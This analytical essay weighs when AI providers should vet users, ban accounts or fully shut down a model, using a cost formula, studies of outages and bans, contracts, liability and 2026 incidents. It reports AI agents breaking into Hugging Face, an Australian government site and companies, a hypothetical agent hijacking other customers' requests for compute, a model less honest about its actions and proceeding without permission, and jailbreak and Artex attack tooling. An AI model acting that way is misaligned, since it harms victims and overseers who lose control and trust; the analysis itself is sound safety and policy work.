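By vetting users, a provider can keep offering a dangerous capability to the people who most need it. The public got Fable 5 with its safeguards. Through Project Glasswing, a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic has since added a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved scientists models with looser biology filters.

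OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber, which started as a pilot in which users proved their identity and companies could apply for a whole team. It now has two tiers. Approval for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, covers only a particular person or service using a particular model and product. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, needs separate approval. Customers of GPT-6 Cyber must also list the network addresses they will use, which should prevent a thief from using a stolen key on another network.

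Knowing who is asking helps when a classifier can't determine intent, as with the catalogue of venom toxins. Vetting also leaves fewer customers for the provider to watch. But it puts honest people at a disadvantage if they are hard to vet, such as students, independent researchers and small companies. OpenAI acknowledged that its programme wouldn't suit everyone and planned to judge individual requests in most cases instead of restricting entire accounts. Anthropic says its classifiers consider "account trust signals", so established customers should face fewer mistaken blocks without applying for special status.

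### Grok's image tools

In January 2026, Elon Musk's social network X restricted an image-editing feature that people had abused on an enormous scale. Users could ask the public X account of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs. On 31 December 2025 Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and users began asking the account to undress women and children in real photographs.

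Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. At least 1.8 million were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated that there were more than 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000.

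On 8 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from the Grok account, and the number of images fell sharply. This cut off free users who wanted ordinary pictures, but left abusers other ways to make images. CNN (2026) found that anyone could still alter a photograph with an "edit image" button on X, and that Grok's separate app and website still made images for free. The following week X stopped the account from depicting real people in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid.

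The restrictions reduced the public abuse. According to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), about half of the images in a sample from the turn of the year showed people in minimal clothing, but by 13–14 January the share had dropped below 10%. Limiting who could use the tool would explain a fall in the number of images, but the fall in the share suggests that X or xAI also changed what Grok would draw. AI Forensics found that Grok could still produce much more explicit material on its website and app, including full nudity.

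Nine Reuters reporters tested this private route with photographs of themselves and one another, telling the chatbot that the subjects had not consented. Grok made sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Reuters couldn't establish whether the lower rate came from a change to the system or from chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same prompts, so an abuser whom X had blocked would have been more likely to get such images from the Grok app than from a large competitor.

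X therefore stopped Grok from publishing such images to a huge audience, which helped the victims, but people could still make them. The company waited nine days after the surge of images began before imposing its first restriction. It would probably have prevented much more abuse by turning off image editing everywhere on the second day while it built a proper filter, and users would have kept the rest of Grok.

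### Where narrower measures fail

Refusals, bans and rerouting all depend on telling misuse from legitimate traffic. A provider that can't do this has to restrict everyone, by slowing all traffic, removing a capability or admitting only vetted customers. Removing a capability works well if it is separate from what most people want. Anthropic could block nearly all biology without much affecting people who used Fable 5 for contracts or spreadsheets. Removal works badly for finding software flaws, because people use the same skill to repair flaws and to exploit them, and losing it would make the model much worse at programming. In that case, vetting is the only measure short of a shutdown that preserves most of the model's value, and it does so only for a small part of the public.

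Narrower measures can also fail when the flaw lies in the model or its safeguards. The most worrying case is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to comply with almost any harmful request. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one without success, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one within a brief initial period. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make each one so slow and expensive to find that it can catch the attackers before they use it widely. If someone published one that was easy to use, banning its users would achieve little, since anyone else could copy it.

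O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a powerful model leaks and people use it to invent attacks on a rival company's safeguards faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping its service on for approved customers, but decides that the leaked model is good enough at hacking to break into those customers' accounts, and withdraws its own model from everyone. The decision to withdraw it from everyone is the weakest step in the argument, because attackers would have to break into particular companies one by one, and limits on which network addresses can connect make this harder. A provider could often keep a vetted service running while it repaired the flaw.

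Vetting customers fails more clearly when the model itself is misbehaving. In the night-time scenario, an agent has been hijacking other customers' requests to gain computing power. After the company cuts off all but its approved customers, about 15% of their requests still go wrong. The company can't safely return to an earlier version because it doesn't yet know whether that version would do the same. Both scenarios are invented, so they can't show how likely such events are.

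Bans also fail when offenders can replace accounts as fast as the provider closes them. For example, if a reseller opens 500 accounts a day and the provider takes an average of four days to find and ban each one, about 2,000 will be working at any time, even though the provider bans 500 a day. To reduce that number, the provider has to find accounts sooner or make them harder to open. Finding them in one day would leave about 500 working. Identity checks that cut new accounts to 50 a day would leave about 200, even if finding each one still took four days.

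Account bans and higher account prices hinder misuse more when it needs many requests. If a service has a 10% chance of catching each harmful request and bans an account on the third catch, an account lasts for about 30 harmful requests. A criminal who needs 50 requests therefore needs only two accounts, and raising the price of an account from $2 to $20 would cost the criminal an extra $36. A company trying to copy a model through 3 million requests a day would need 100,000 new accounts daily at the same detection rate, and the price increase would cost it an extra $1.8 million a day.

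## When a full shutdown is worth its cost to legitimate users

Even the best combination of bans, filters and vetting lets some misuse through. Whether a provider should then withdraw the model from everyone depends on four quantities. H is the expected harm per hour from rogue traffic if nobody acts, and n is the share of that harm that the best narrower measure would stop. Of the harm that remains, m is the share that would move to another model or provider after a shutdown. V is what legitimate users would lose per hour of shutdown, beyond what they already lose under the narrower measure.

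With the narrower measure in place, harm of H(1−n) continues every hour. A full shutdown ends it on this provider's service, but the share m reappears elsewhere, so the shutdown is better when

H(1−n)(1−m) > V

Equivalently, H must be greater than V divided by (1−n)(1−m). Offenders whom the narrower measure blocks may also move elsewhere, but they would do so after a shutdown too, so their displacement does not affect the comparison.

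The table uses invented figures and assumes that V is $5 million an hour.

| Narrower measure stops (n) | Share of the rest that would move elsewhere (m) | Harm that only a shutdown prevents | A shutdown is better if H is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 5% of H | $100 million an hour |
| 90% | 0% | 10% of H | $50 million an hour |
| 0% | 0% | all of H | $5 million an hour |
| 90% | 95% | 0.5% of H | $1 billion an hour |

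The highest threshold is 200 times the lowest, even though customers lose the same amount in every row. A provider therefore needs to know what its other measures can do and where offenders would go at least as well as it knows what its customers would lose.

H is an expected value, so a small chance of a disaster counts. If rogue traffic has a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm an hour and otherwise does none, H is $100 million. At that level a shutdown only breaks even in the top row, but H is 20 times the threshold when no other measure works and the misuse can't move.

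Providers will often be unsure how well their bans are working. Suppose a provider thinks its bans are equally likely to stop 90% of the harm or none of it. On average, 55% of the harm continues, and if half of that would move elsewhere after a shutdown, the threshold is about $18 million. This is much closer to the $10 million threshold for bans that stop nothing than to the $100 million threshold for bans that stop 90% of the harm.

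Whether a shutdown is worth its cost can also change within a day. Suppose expected harm is $30 million an hour. At noon, staff can't tell harmful requests from the rest, and the offenders have no other model ready to use. The threshold for a shutdown is then $5 million an hour, so the provider should shut the service down. By evening, staff have found most of the offending accounts, and half of the remaining offenders have another model. The threshold has risen to $100 million an hour, so the provider should switch the service back on.

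### What losing access costs

The clearest evidence on what legitimate users lose in a shutdown comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late April. Developers in nearby countries kept their access, so economists could compare the two groups before and after the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

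That figure measures only the fall in the chance that a developer published a finished version of a program on a given day, which was just 2.4% on average to begin with. It applies only to developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity showed no statistically significant change. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the dip came from time people spent getting round the block. Google searches for VPNs jumped in Italy on the first working day.

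A year later the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared the output of more than 36,000 developers in the four working days before the ban and the four after it. This time they found no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, only a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, probably because its mistakes lost beginners more time than it saved them. In one test the paper cites, ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong.

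Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over four months among 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal. During the ban, code contributions fell by 6.4% and developers' use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, developers reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6% more. Beginners lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the study, since software goes through weeks of design, testing and correction. Their study is the better guide to a shutdown that lasts weeks, and the four-day study is the better guide to its first days.

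Both probably understate the harm a shutdown would do to legitimate users now. The ban left Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot available, and people could get ChatGPT back with a VPN, which wouldn't work if the provider itself had withdrawn the model. Most people in 2023 also typed their questions into a chat window, whereas businesses now run software that sends requests all day and stops working when those requests fail. However, customers now have more good substitutes.

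A shutdown that costs each user a few dollars an hour can cost users millions in total. In an invented example, a million people are using a model at a given moment, their time is worth $50 an hour, and losing the model cuts their output by the 6.4% that Bonabi and colleagues measured. Each loses $3.20 an hour, for a total of $3.2 million an hour. The $5 million in the table would correspond to about 1.6 million such users.

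Outages are a second way to study V, because they take a model away from everyone without warning. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), the internet-measurement company Ookla counted the days when users reported more than ten times the normal number of faults with a leading AI platform. There were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, of which 39 were for Claude. The count is a poor measure of loss, because a user who reports a fault may have lost a day's work or only a minute.

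On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini all had trouble at about the same time. Users filed more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT alone, its highest number in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Claude was slow for nearly three hours and ChatGPT for just over two, according to the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), which adds that the world didn't stop. Most users can evidently wait a few hours, but these outages don't show whether they could wait several weeks, as customers of the two withdrawn Claude models had to in June.

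The September outage also weakens the usual advice to keep a second supplier. Cursor uses models from several companies, but it still failed because Grok and Claude had problems at the same time. If one large provider shut down, its customers would all turn to the others within minutes, which might overload them.

Public evidence about hospitals, banks and government bodies is thin. ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*, from the English chartered accountants' institute, reports that OpenAI has given organisations including UK banks access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a specialist security model. Losing it would weaken their defences but wouldn't necessarily stop a bank from processing payments. For a hospital, the harm depends on what the AI is used for. If software that turns dictation into notes stops working, doctors can type for a few hours. If a model decides which scans a radiologist sees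 first, and the hospital no longer has staff to do the sorting, a patient could die. If a life is valued at $10 million, one death in a six-hour shutdown would add about $1.7 million an hour to V.

A provider could keep the service available to such customers through an approved list, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but it has to identify them before the emergency.

Even a short shutdown also causes some one-off losses. Customers' engineers have to stop other work to move their software to another model, and some will do so even if the service returns that evening. If these losses came to $60 million, they would add $10 million an hour to the cost of a six-hour shutdown, raising V from $5 million to $15 million and the threshold in the table's top row from $100 million to $300 million. Over a 60-hour shutdown, they would add only $1 million an hour.

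### How much misuse would move elsewhere

Displacement depends on whether offenders need this particular model. For ordinary cybercrime, evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that many don't. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the hacking software attackers have been pairing with cheap open models or resold access exploits familiar weaknesses and uses tools that a typical attacker could already get. The speed, cost and persistence of attacks have changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a count of 8,105 computers running software of this kind.

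Artex is the best known of these programs. A Chinese security engineer published it in summer 2026, saying it was for authorised security tests. It has no model of its own and works with whichever one the user connects, including Claude and GPT. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes an alert the FBI issued about it on 13 November. In the attackers' copies that the FBI examined, Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. They are cheap and good enough, and they showed no obvious safeguards when the user presented an attack as a security test.

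The author took Artex off GitHub on 8 October, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition continued to spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet up to late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of these panels belong to researchers and defenders. A developer who tried to withdraw an open-weight model could expect copies to keep spreading in much the same way.

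However, these figures describe people who have already left the closed models or never used them. Shutting down Claude or GPT would not affect them, so the harm they do isn't part of H for those services. The people who matter for m are those who still use a closed model despite its price and safeguards, and they certainly exist. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompts that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from attackers' own computers, which ran tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

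Some misusers may stay because the closed models do the job better, and they would do less harm after a shutdown. Others pay nothing because they use stolen keys. Greig reports that Amazon found groups that used Artex to steal keys to AI models and then used those keys to run further thefts. After a shutdown, these groups would presumably steal keys to a different model. Misusers can easily move to another closed service in any case, and Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets now sell jailbroken models to people who can't do the jailbreaking themselves.

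Companies that copy models are better prepared than most criminals to get around a block. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes companies that spread their requests over several providers and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. Banning them from a single channel therefore doesn't stop them. Withdrawing a model from every channel would stop them from copying it, but they could then concentrate on a competitor's model.

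If an offender does need the best model available, the benefit of a shutdown depends on how soon an open-weight model catches up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models' scores on a combined benchmark index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The delay was probably longer for hacking. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) cites an estimate of six to seven months by the research group Epoch AI for another pair of models, and says the gap could widen to nine months because of limits on Chinese companies' access to chips and on their copying of American models.

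Withdrawing a brand-new model keeps its abilities from offenders for perhaps three to nine months, provided no competitor sells an equally good one. Withdrawing a six-month-old model may achieve almost nothing, because an equivalent could already be free to download. These estimates are averages over many skills, and a particular dangerous skill may spread sooner or later.

Offenders who move may also do less harm with the replacement, so m has to measure the share of harm that continues, not the share of offenders who move. If half of the offenders move to a weaker model and do 60% as much harm as before, m is 30%.

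Several providers could shut down together to reduce displacement, but their customers would also lose their substitutes. Suppose one provider acting alone faces a V of $5 million and 90% displacement, and its bans stop 90% of the harm. Its threshold is $500 million an hour. If a joint shutdown cut displacement to 50% but raised V to $20 million, the threshold would be $400 million, only 20% lower. The joint shutdown would also stop misuse that started on the other providers' services, which could make it worthwhile.

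### Reasons to shut down early

Customers can usually catch up after losing a day's work, but nobody can recall a released pathogen or make stolen medical records secret again, which is a strong reason to act before the evidence is complete. Suppose staff need six hours to find out whether an alarm is genuine. Shutting down while they check costs customers $30 million at the V used above. If the alarm is genuine, the shutdown prevents all $10 billion of the harm that would otherwise occur. Shutting down is then worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 0.3% chance of being genuine.

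A provider whose alarms were all at that threshold would shut down needlessly about 330 times for every disaster it averted. Adding the $60 million of one-off costs raises the threshold to 0.9%, or about 110 needless shutdowns per disaster averted. Few customers would stay with a service that did this, so the rule makes sense only if such alarms are very rare. Cutting the time to check an alarm from six hours to one would save $25 million per shutdown but would not reduce the one-off costs.

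Slow detection is another reason to act early. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, points out that investigators often can't tell from the traces of an attack whether AI was used, so the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than anyone can prove. Judging customers by their requests will also get harder. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* predicts that the most dangerous users will stand out less by their requests than by the software they build around a model to link the steps of an attack. That software usually runs on the offender's computers, where the provider can't inspect it. Providers are therefore likely to underestimate H and overestimate n, and both errors make them too slow to shut down.

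According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and a break-in involving the backup service ConnectWise exposed more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns against critical infrastructure, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the FBI didn't say which US agencies were targets. These reports give some idea of the scale but no figure for H. Since most of the Artex attackers seem to have used Chinese models, little of the damage would count towards H for an American provider anyway.

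Slow detection also limits what a shutdown can do. TJ Marlin, head of Guardrail Technologies, supports the idea of a legal kill switch but told Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that "You can't shut down what you never saw." He added that stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, such as gaining a foothold in a victim's network. Some Artex attacks gained administrator-level access in less than three hours. A shutdown the next morning would prevent later attacks but not help those victims, so H should include only harm still to come.

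A shutdown is most clearly justified under the formula when a rogue agent relies on one provider's model and hides among other customers' requests. The agent can't take its next step without an answer from the model, so there is no displacement. If staff can't find its requests, narrower measures won't stop it. A shutdown is then worth its cost if expected harm exceeds V, which is $5 million an hour in the table.

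The agent may depend less on the provider's model than it appears to. Artex shows that software can work with almost any model, so a capable agent could have a replacement ready, and programs it has already installed elsewhere would keep running. Before withdrawing the model from everyone, the provider can test this by refusing, for ten minutes, all requests that use tools. If the harmful activity stops, the provider has found a narrower measure that works without affecting people who use chat. If the activity continues, the agent may be sending its commands as ordinary text or running on another model, and a full shutdown might not stop it either.

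### Reasons to hold back

The losses from a shutdown are spread across so many people that nobody adds them up. One hospital paralysed by ransomware will make the news, but a million people who each lose $3 in an hour won't, so officials and executives who worry about blame will focus more on the hospital. Users may not know what they would lose. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a study in which office workers kept diaries while going without language models for four days, is based on the premise that people often see how much they rely on a technology only when it breaks down. A provider does notice its lost revenue, but customers usually lose more than they would have paid.

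Victims of AI-assisted crime often don't know that AI was involved, so the harm from misuse is undercounted too. Providers can correct the undercount of losses to legitimate users (V) by measuring them before a shutdown. Every outage shows which customers move to another model, which wait and which stop work. Anthropic had 39 days with service problems in a single quarter, so it should have plenty of data.

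A shutdown can also take tools away from the people who defend computers. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that the June 2026 withdrawal did this. She says the jailbreak that prompted it amounted to asking the model to "fix this code", which defenders do every day, and that attackers could still use Chinese models with fewer safeguards. If losing the model lets attackers do an extra $3 million of damage an hour, V rises from $5 million to $8 million, and the threshold in the top row of the table rises from $100 million to $160 million.

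The size of this effect depends on what defenders can use instead. Hugging Face found a replacement, but it had unusual resources. The NCSC says that good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. Martin reports that David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now because automated defence isn't mature enough to rely on. These last two points suggest that defenders would lose little in the first hours of a shutdown. They would lose more over several weeks, because they also use frontier models to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks, and unrepaired flaws would accumulate.

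The loss of trust is harder to estimate. Rostoum thinks the lesson for allied governments is that the United States can cut off American models at any moment. Some customers who expect another shutdown will keep a tested replacement, which lowers V the next time. Others will move to open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider can look for misuse or switch the model off, so each needless shutdown makes later ones less effective.

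A provider that shut down a dangerous model would lose trust, but it would probably lose more by leaving the model running until it caused a disaster. Customers can plan for a shutdown if they know in advance what would trigger it and which older model would stay available.

Being able to shut down a service creates risks even if the provider never does so. Marlin warns that criminals will want to steal a provider's shutdown button, forge an order to press it or hold it for ransom. If a shutdown costs customers $5 million an hour, a forged order that stood for a day would cost them $120 million. The provider could require two people to confirm each order and call back whoever sent it, but these checks would also delay a genuine shutdown. If that shutdown would prevent $100 million of harm an hour, a ten-minute delay would allow about $17 million of harm.

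## What providers gain and lose by stopping

Comparing H with V counts everyone's losses, but the provider, which usually makes the decision, bears only some of them. If it stops, it loses sales, customers and perhaps its lead over rivals. Its customers bear most of their own losses, and strangers suffer most of the harm from misuse. A provider may therefore stop too late or too early even if it estimates every quantity correctly.

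### Sales, customers and the lead over rivals

Lost sales are probably the least of a provider's losses. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly $20 billion for OpenAI's annual revenue, or about $55 million a day and $2.3 million an hour. The estimate is probably out of date, but even if revenue has since doubled, an hour's sales are worth less than the $5 million that customers lose in the illustration above. The loss in the first hours would be lower than the hourly figure, because monthly subscribers have already paid.

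Losing customers for good can cost a provider more than the sales it misses during a shutdown. Customers who pay per request can send the next one to a rival, and a firm whose software already supports several models can switch within hours. If a shutdown drove away 5% of a provider's $20 billion in annual revenue, it would lose $1 billion a year, about as much as it would lose in sales during an 18-day shutdown. Providers also need growth to pay for their computers. eWeek puts OpenAI's planned spending at $1.4 trillion over eight to ten years, or seven to nine times that revenue each year.

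A provider that stops its service could lose business to close rivals. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company, reports that Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

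Investors could punish a shutdown much more heavily than customers do. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and was soon worth around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A 1% fall in its shares would cost their owners about $13 billion. But the shares rose about 7% on 30 November, when Anthropic announced a delay to its next model. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Anthropic was a private company when it withdrew two models in June, so nobody knows how its shareholders would react to the withdrawal of a product already on sale.

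A provider that admits a flaw also risks being ordered to do more than it had planned. After the June directive against Anthropic, officials decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and split the model into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). A company that expected to fix a weakness in two days might hesitate to report it if it would probably face a ban lasting weeks.

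Candour can also help a company's opponents in court. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, shows with quotations that the motion relied on OpenAI's own warnings about AI and presented the request as an answer to the company's "cry for help". OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on rules for the whole industry.

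But keeping quiet can hurt providers too. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June, and the company took almost three months to tell the government. The delay drew official criticism, and a parliamentary inquiry is under way, according to Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*. Google revealed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

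### What the contracts allow

Standard contracts do little to stop a provider from switching off its service. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses. OpenAI introduced a newer version on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI, May 2025 |
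|---|---|---|
| When it may suspend a customer who has broken no rules | A risk to or attack on any of its services, a legal ban, a material rise in costs, or the loss of a necessary supplier | A legal requirement or a security emergency |
| Notice | Reasonable efforts to give written notice, with no minimum period | Reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, but no warning where that is reasonably necessary |
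| Extent | Any part of the service, or all of it | Reasonable efforts to limit the suspension to what the emergency requires |
| Compensation for lost profits | None | None, with exceptions such as gross negligence |
| Limit on other claims | Fees for the previous 12 months, and nothing for a suspension | Fees for the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence |

Neither company promises uninterrupted service in these terms. A large customer may have negotiated a guarantee, but a small one has little protection. If a shop that pays $2,000 a month for a model loses $100,000 in orders during a shutdown, it can't recover the lost profits, and OpenAI's terms would normally cap any other claim at $24,000.

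Anthropic can clearly suspend everyone if hackers attack its own systems. Its grounds for suspension fit less well if an extortion gang uses Claude to rob a retailer, because the danger is to the retailer. Anthropic would have to argue that the gang's method of getting past the safeguards is itself a risk to the service. That argument is plausible, and because Anthropic's liability is limited, it would lose little if an arbitrator rejected it.

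OpenAI's promise to limit a suspension gives it a reason to choose narrower measures. If it closed its whole API when banning one reseller would have been enough, customers could argue that it had broken the agreement, though they would struggle to recover much money.

The cap in these contracts doesn't limit claims by people who never accepted the terms, such as a hospital that criminals attack with Claude's help. Both companies require customers to cover outsiders' claims that arise from the customer's misuse, but a criminal is unlikely to pay. Anthropic also holds customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, so a firm whose key was stolen might have to pay part of a claim.

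### Who should pay for the harm

Liability gives a provider a financial reason to prevent harm to strangers. The main dispute in 2026 is whether AI companies should pay for all the harm their agents do (strict liability) or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented (negligence). Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that American courts would impose strict liability under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Under negligence, victims would have to show that the company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model. Carelessness is hard to prove while standards of care are still emerging, but Calo thinks negligence law can improve safety, as it has in computer security.

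Several companies may share the blame, including the one that made the model, the cloud company that hosts it and the business that deployed the agent. Anat Lior, of Drexel University, told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. She also thinks courts can sometimes infer fault from what happened, without understanding how the model reached its decision. If a driverless car runs a red light, for example, a court doesn't need to inspect its software. From December 2026, a European Union directive will make it easier to claim compensation for damage caused by defective commercial AI software.

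The formula in the previous section can be adapted to show how liability affects a shutdown. Let s be the share of the remaining harm that the provider expects to pay for, and R what it loses per hour by stopping. If it cares only about money, it stops when

sH(1−n) > R

V is left out because customers bear their own losses, and the displaced share, m, is left out because a rival would have to pay for harm that moved to its service. The table below uses the earlier invented case, in which narrower measures stop 90% of the harm and a shutdown is worthwhile overall if H is above $100 million an hour. It assumes that R is $3 million an hour.

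| Share of the harm the provider pays for (s) | It stops if H is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | $600 million an hour |
| 30% | $100 million an hour |
| 100% | $30 million an hour |

A provider that pays for little of the harm stops much too late, while one that pays for all of it stops too early, at less than a third of the right threshold of $100 million. If the fully liable provider also had to compensate its customers for the shutdown, stopping would cost it $8 million an hour and its threshold would rise to $80 million.

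In practice s is probably low, because victims who don't know that a criminal used AI can't sue its maker. A company also can't pay out more than it is worth, so a $1.3 trillion company would lose no more from a $3 trillion disaster than from a $2 trillion one. Amodei wants companies to pay for harm that results from a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. He also thinks that liability needs to work alongside regulation. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees on both points.

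In a negligence suit, internal messages in which staff discuss a warning and decide to carry on could be a victim's best evidence. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack on Hugging Face, and Alabama's has issued a subpoena. OpenAI also faces about a dozen lawsuits over other alleged harms, including deaths that the plaintiffs link to ChatGPT.

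### The models that companies held back in 2026

Companies also stop because their leaders fear what might happen, or because a reputation for caution helps them. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and evidence that people could lose control of AI. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then usually become more interested in the practice.

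After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported significant costs and delays to its research. The company also restricted tests of models that could run code or reach outside systems. Its products stayed on sale, and most of its research continued.

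In late September OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to continue without asking permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business. thezvi points out that GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier, so customers still had a very recent model. OpenAI also planned to train later GPT-6 models from the same base, so it did not lose all its work.

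Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company paused general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. It also delayed initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

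All these decisions held back future models, and neither company withdrew a model that customers were already using. Delaying an unreleased model doesn't disrupt customers' products, and the provider can keep selling its existing models. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before it announced its pause. These decisions are good evidence that providers will accept some delay for safety, but weak evidence that they would switch off their main source of income.

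Outsiders can't easily check a provider's claim that it delayed training. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. But in its October stock-market filing, the company told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so some delay probably did occur.

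### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents running a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company acted only after an internal service failed on 4 July. It took the service offline, cancelled passwords and keys, and resumed evaluations on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face within days. OpenAI began to stop the evaluation runs on 19 July, when another alert came in 22 days after the first.

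Staff elsewhere at OpenAI had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders handling the July problem didn't understand their significance. The company had also left its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning off for these evaluations. It later found that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted after the attack shifts the burden of proof, but only for the most severe alerts. A rule like this would probably have required the June team to stop the run, because the team had found that the activity was real. But that would have happened only if the company had classed the alert as severe, and the team evidently didn't think it was.

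The 30 minutes start when staff receive the alert. Fortune (2026) reports that the monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an agent could have up to an hour before anyone stops it. OpenAI wants its systems to eventually shut down severe cases without waiting for a person.

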